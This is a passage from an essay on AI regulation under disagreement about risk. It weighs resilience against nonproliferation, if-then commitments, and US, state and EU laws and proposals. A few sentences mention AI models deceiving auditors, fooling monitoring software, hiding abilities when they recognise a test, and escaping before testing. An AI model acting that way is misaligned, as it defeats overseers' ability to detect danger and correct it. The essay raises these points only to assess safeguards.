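The paper considers every group of policies except the last "no regret." It admits that spreading AI widely might make a superintelligent system harder to control, and recommends doing it cautiously for now and being ready to change course. However, nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it, so a government that changed its mind could stop only later releases. Someone who cares about option value should therefore treat open release differently from, say, appointing a second regulator.

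The history of the internet supports the case for resilience. When worms began to spread through computer networks, companies wrote safer browsers and operating systems, paid people to report flaws, and released fixes faster. Nobody restricted access to computers. Software that finds flaws far faster than any person has been free for years, and it has helped defenders more than attackers. Biological attacks require materials, equipment and practical skill as well as knowledge. Screening orders for synthetic DNA makes such an attack harder whether the attacker learned from a chatbot or a textbook.

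Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nonproliferation is hard to enforce and fails badly. The methods for building AI are widely known and computing keeps getting cheaper, so restrictions have to become harsher to keep working. If only a few companies can build advanced models, only their staff can study them closely, and a flaw in one model exposes the many businesses that depend on it, as happened when worms attacked Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

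American controls on chip exports give some support to the claim about enforcement. Chinese developers had been able to rent computing power on restricted chips through data centres in other countries. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued a rule to close this loophole only on 16 November. The controls leaked, but developers who have to rent chips abroad may still get fewer of them.

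A short restriction can also make resilience more effective. Suppose a new model would help criminals attack hospitals, causing £1 billion of damage a month until the hospitals have repaired their software, which takes eight months. If criminals get the model today and the repairs start today, the damage is £8 billion. If criminals get it five months later and the hospitals use that time for repairs, the damage is £3 billion. If the hospitals wait until the attacks begin, the damage is still £8 billion. If extra money cut the repair time to four months and repairs started today, the damage would be £4 billion without a restriction and zero with a five-month one. A government that invests in resilience therefore has more reason to delay a dangerous model's release than one that doesn't.

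Resilience also has weak points. It cannot help after extinction, so defences against extinction have to work the first time. Narayanan and Kapoor think the same defences that stop human attackers will help against misaligned AI, which is plausible unless the AI is much better at attacking than any human. They also wrote that AI's risks arise mainly when people use it, not while companies develop it. The attack on Hugging Face began inside a company's own test, so rules that applied only to products on sale would not have covered it.

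Their most awkward problem is that governments have neglected resilience for years. They admit this in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, from May 2026, and explain that resilience needs laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. A fair comparison has to allow for incompetence on both sides, since Congress may never fund a resilience programme and companies may easily evade a ban.

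### What makes a restriction extraordinary

The May essay is a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees that AI's economic effects have so far been ordinary, with American unemployment below 5%. But he thinks its dangers make it unlike earlier technologies, because models develop abilities that their makers did not foresee and could soon become dangerous in many fields. He concludes that AI is abnormal, which implies support for what he calls "extraordinary regulations" that stop companies from selling products judged too dangerous.

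Kapoor and Narayanan answer that such measures need an unusually strong justification. They give three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

- It restricts people because of harm that someone expects, not harm that has happened.
- It limits the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose tool a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

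A measure with more of these features needs a stronger case. Kapoor and Narayanan consider chip export controls modest and rank voluntary pre-release testing low on the scale. Licences for every new model and bans on open models would rank much higher. They fear that one restriction will lead to another, and they ask people like Thompson to say where they would stop.

American officials once tried to restrict encryption because criminals might use it, and they investigated a programmer for releasing encryption software. Courts and later governments removed most of the limits, and online banking now depends on encryption. The example shows that a government can exaggerate a danger and overlook a benefit. But there was no concern that encryption software would start attacking companies by itself, as there is with AI.

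That difference matters for the mark about responsibility, which fits misuse much better than loss of control. If a company's own agents break into another business, a rule requiring the company to contain them restricts the party that created the danger. The mark about normal government concerns how officials adopt a measure, not how much it restricts anyone. A mild reporting rule that a president imposed by emergency order would have this mark, but a permanent ban passed by Congress would not. So counting marks is a poor way to compare two measures, though each mark is a reason to ask for more justification.

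Thompson can also answer the objection that governments shouldn't act before harm has happened. If developers discover what a model can do only after releasing it, a government that waits for demonstrated harm leaves the public to find the danger. His case is weaker on remedies, because he doesn't say which products he would block or who would decide.

### Who could reasonably object

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to restrictions on moral grounds, arguing that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government would break this rule if it closed a laboratory because of a religious prophecy, even one its ministers sincerely believed. They think it would also break the rule if it required AI developers to be licensed because of estimates of extinction risk, which they consider unreliable. In their experience,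 many scholars who opposed California's failed 2024 AI safety bill did so because they thought the state was exceeding its authority.

People exposed to the danger can use the same principle. A mother who fears that AI will kill her children can say that the government lets companies take this risk only because it believes the danger is small or the benefits are worth it. She can reasonably reject both beliefs, and nobody asked for her consent. Many Americans also want the government to do more. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg survey in which 65% of Americans said their government had done too little to regulate AI, though they may not all reject the decision to build it.

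The usual reply is that the state coerces a company when it forbids a product, whereas if the state does nothing, any danger comes from the company. This difference matters, and it explains why governments normally have to justify banning something but not allowing it. But freedom does not include a right to endanger other people. Whether a developer is only using its own freedom or is endangering others depends on how dangerous its systems are, which is what people disagree about.

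If every reasonable objection were a veto, governments could neither restrict AI nor leave it alone. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's more useful approach, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), is to compare the strongest objection to each option. A company that has to wait two months for an audit loses some money. If the danger is realistic, a mother who fears for her children has a stronger objection to the government's refusal to require the audit. A decades-long halt is different, because a patient who dies waiting for a cure also has a very strong objection. Comparing objections therefore favours cheap safeguards with little need to estimate probabilities, but for a halt we would still have to ask how likely the cure and the catastrophe are.

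### Cheap enough and strong enough

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prefer *robust* policies, which help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. By this standard, a precaution against AI should be worth having even if the danger is negligible. People who fear AI can equally demand that the precautions be enough if the danger is great.

| Measure | Worth having if the danger is negligible? | Enough if the danger is great? |
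|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Yes, because ordinary accidents matter too | No, because they reveal dangers without stopping them |
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Yes, because people can misuse DNA without AI | Only against engineered diseases |
| Holding back a model only if tests find a dangerous ability and its safeguards fail | Mostly, if false alarms are rare | Perhaps, if the tests work and the model can't escape first |
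| Releasing powerful models openly | Yes | No, and it could make the danger worse |
| A lasting worldwide halt | No | Perhaps, if governments can enforce it |
| A permanent halt in one country | No | No, if other countries continue |

Only the conditional rule has a real chance of passing both tests. Several cheap measures might also be enough together. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20%, and each of five measures independently prevents half of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. Together they would lower the chance to

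20% × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.6%.

But a system that can deceive an auditor may also be able to fool the monitoring software. If all five measures failed in the same cases, the chance would fall only to 10%. Someone who thinks the danger is great should therefore ask how a set of safeguards could fail together before accepting it as a substitute for a slowdown.

Doing nothing isn't a robust policy either, because it is harmless only if the danger is small. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly point out that nonproliferation would do damage if AI turned out to be a normal technology, but the open models they prefer could also do damage if AI turned out to be more dangerous than that. No major decision about AI is safe under every view of the risk, so a government that accepted only such decisions could neither allow AI nor forbid it. Governments can still choose robust measures first and ask for stronger evidence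 before adopting others.

### Looking for evidence and deciding in advance what to do with it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an *evidence dilemma*. If a government acts early, it may adopt rules that turn out to be useless or harmful and are hard to remove, but if it waits for conclusive evidence, it may leave people unprotected when the danger arrives.

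Evidence-seeking policy eases the dilemma. Stephen Casper and two other computer scientists argued for it in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They point out that demanding strong evidence before regulating can mean that nobody ever collects it, because the companies control most of the information and have little reason to share bad news. For decades, the tobacco industry called for more research while people kept dying. Casper and his colleagues conclude that regulation should aim first to help people identify and study the risks. Their 15 goals include registers of models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Most of these would show the public what companies are doing without limiting what they may build.

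The experts who advised California's governor reached similar conclusions in their June 2025 report on frontier AI policy, which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. They wanted companies to publish their safety practices and outsiders to check them. They also accepted simulations and the history of other industries as evidence, so that governments could act before a disaster happened.

A sceptic can support such rules in the hope that they will show the danger to be small. But evidence changes nothing unless somebody acts on it, and both sides will be tempted to reinterpret an alarming result. *If-then commitments* are meant to prevent this. In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Holden Karnofsky gives the example of a model that could guide a beginner through building a weapon of mass destruction. A company promises that *if* a model has that ability,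 *then* the company will stop customers from easily getting such help from it, and will delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready.

People who disagree about the risk can accept the same conditional commitment to delay. Suppose the delay would cost £2 billion. A sceptic who thinks there is a 2% chance that next year's model will trigger it expects the commitment to cost only £40 million on average. Someone more worried, who puts the chance at 50%, expects it to cost £1 billion but thinks the protection is worth the money.

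This doesn't work for every sceptic. Some may expect the model to have the ability but think it harmless, because terrorists would still lack the materials. They would see the rule as repeatedly delaying useful models for no benefit. They might accept it if the company could release the model once laboratories screened every DNA order for dangerous sequences, which would combine the commitment with a resilience measure.

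If-then commitments depend on tests that detect a dangerous ability in time. Models that recognise a test might hide what they can do, and a model could escape before anyone has tested it. A company can also rewrite a voluntary commitment once keeping it becomes expensive. A law can stop companies from abandoning the tests, though it can't improve them.

### The laws and proposals of 2025 and 2026

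Someone who thinks that extinction from AI is absurd can support laws on AI safety for the same reasons they support lift inspections. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reports for the most powerful models. New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. Illinois goes further and requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In the autumn, California set up a process for validating auditors. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

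Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce risks that could spread through society. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test these models, fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, and restrict or withdraw a model. To support these powers, people have to believe that some models could do widespread damage and that officials can recognise which ones. They can still think most models are safe, because the Commission can leave those alone.

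On 29 September President Trump signed a voluntary accord with executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Each company promised to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of the whole system. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor and no shared testing method. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor and still keep its promise. The signatories left open whether the steps should become law.

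Amodei's September proposals go further. He wants outside evaluators to work inside each AI company permanently, with the same access as employees, as supervisors do in some banks. METR's investigators, by contrast, had only six days at OpenAI and needed an invitation. Amodei also wants democratic countries, and then the whole world, to coordinate on safety and the pace of development. The proposal for evaluators is the easiest to defend without agreeing on the risk, because they would produce evidence while leaving companies free to build.

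Supporting a slower pace requires stronger beliefs. Amodei thinks that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous ones. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A supporter therefore has to believe that the danger is growing faster than people can learn to control it, and that researchers would use the extra time well.

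Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company could benefit from limits that make it harder for others to catch up. That is a reason for a government to set the rules, but it doesn't show that slowing down is wrong. Agreements between companies to slow down also raise problems under competition law, and Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued over this. Amodei wants voluntary standards alongside legislation because "passing laws can take time" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

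In November Amodei proposed five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace overall. He said evaluators had begun working with Anthropic. He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

The main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require safety plans, incident reports and independent reviews (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). An earlier draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in one of a few listed ways, such as a cyberattack (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). This threshold was a shrewd choice because experts and superforecasters give similar estimates for disasters that kill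 about 50 people, so legislators can use it without taking sides about extinction. The draft's audit rules would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, which would have limited the harm from a mistake.

The FRONTIER Act also contains a more drastic power. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This power would impose no burden while unused, but it would help only if officials recognised the danger in time. In May the government was reportedly considering a regime in which some models would need official clearance before release (The National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*). Such a rule would delay even models that turned out to be safe. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative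 Greg Casar have announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. The ban would be hard to justify to anyone who doesn't already think such systems would be uncontrollable.

By 1 December Congress had passed none of this. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, possibly without her Republican co-author. Her version would add audits of AI that helps build its successors, and would override only weaker state laws. Democrats take control of both houses in January, and a federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February.

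Each of these measures depends on some belief about the risk, and each would cost something if that belief were wrong:

| Measure | The belief about risk it needs | Its cost if that belief is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No new rules | The danger is negligible, or rules can't reduce it | People have no added protection against an avoidable catastrophe |
| Stronger defences for hospitals, power grids and laboratories | These systems face serious threats, whether or not AI causes them | Some money goes on defences that nobody needed |
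| Published safety plans and incident reports (California, New York) | AI can cause serious accidents that companies might not disclose | Paperwork |
| Audits (Illinois, the FRONTIER Act) | Companies may miss or hide serious faults that outsiders can find | Fees, some delay, and false reassurance if auditors miss the faults too |
| The White House accord | Companies will control the danger without legal force | A careless company carries on unchecked |
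| Embedded evaluators (Amodei) | Danger can appear during development, and insiders may overlook it | Fees and a greater chance of leaked secrets |
| If-then commitments | Certain abilities are dangerous without safeguards, and tests can detect them | Delays to harmless models, or a dangerous one that passes |
| Power to restrict or withdraw models (EU) | A few models could do widespread damage, and officials can identify them | People lose the use of harmless models |
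| Power to suspend development (the FRONTIER Act) | A catastrophe could be imminent before release, and officials would notice | Officials stop useful work, or rely on a power that they use too late |
| Official clearance before release | Dangerous models are common enough to justify making safe ones wait | Delays to safe models, and an advantage for companies that can afford to wait |
| Limits on chip exports | The spread of powerful AI to rivals is a serious danger, and the limits slow it down | Lost sales, and rivals who build their own chips |
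| A slower pace for all leading companies (Amodei) | The danger is growing faster than people can control it, and time would help | Later cures and growth, and a smaller lead over countries that don't slow down |
| Permanent ban on superintelligence (Sanders and Casar) | Nobody will ever be able to make such systems safe enough | The loss of everything that safe superintelligence could have provided |
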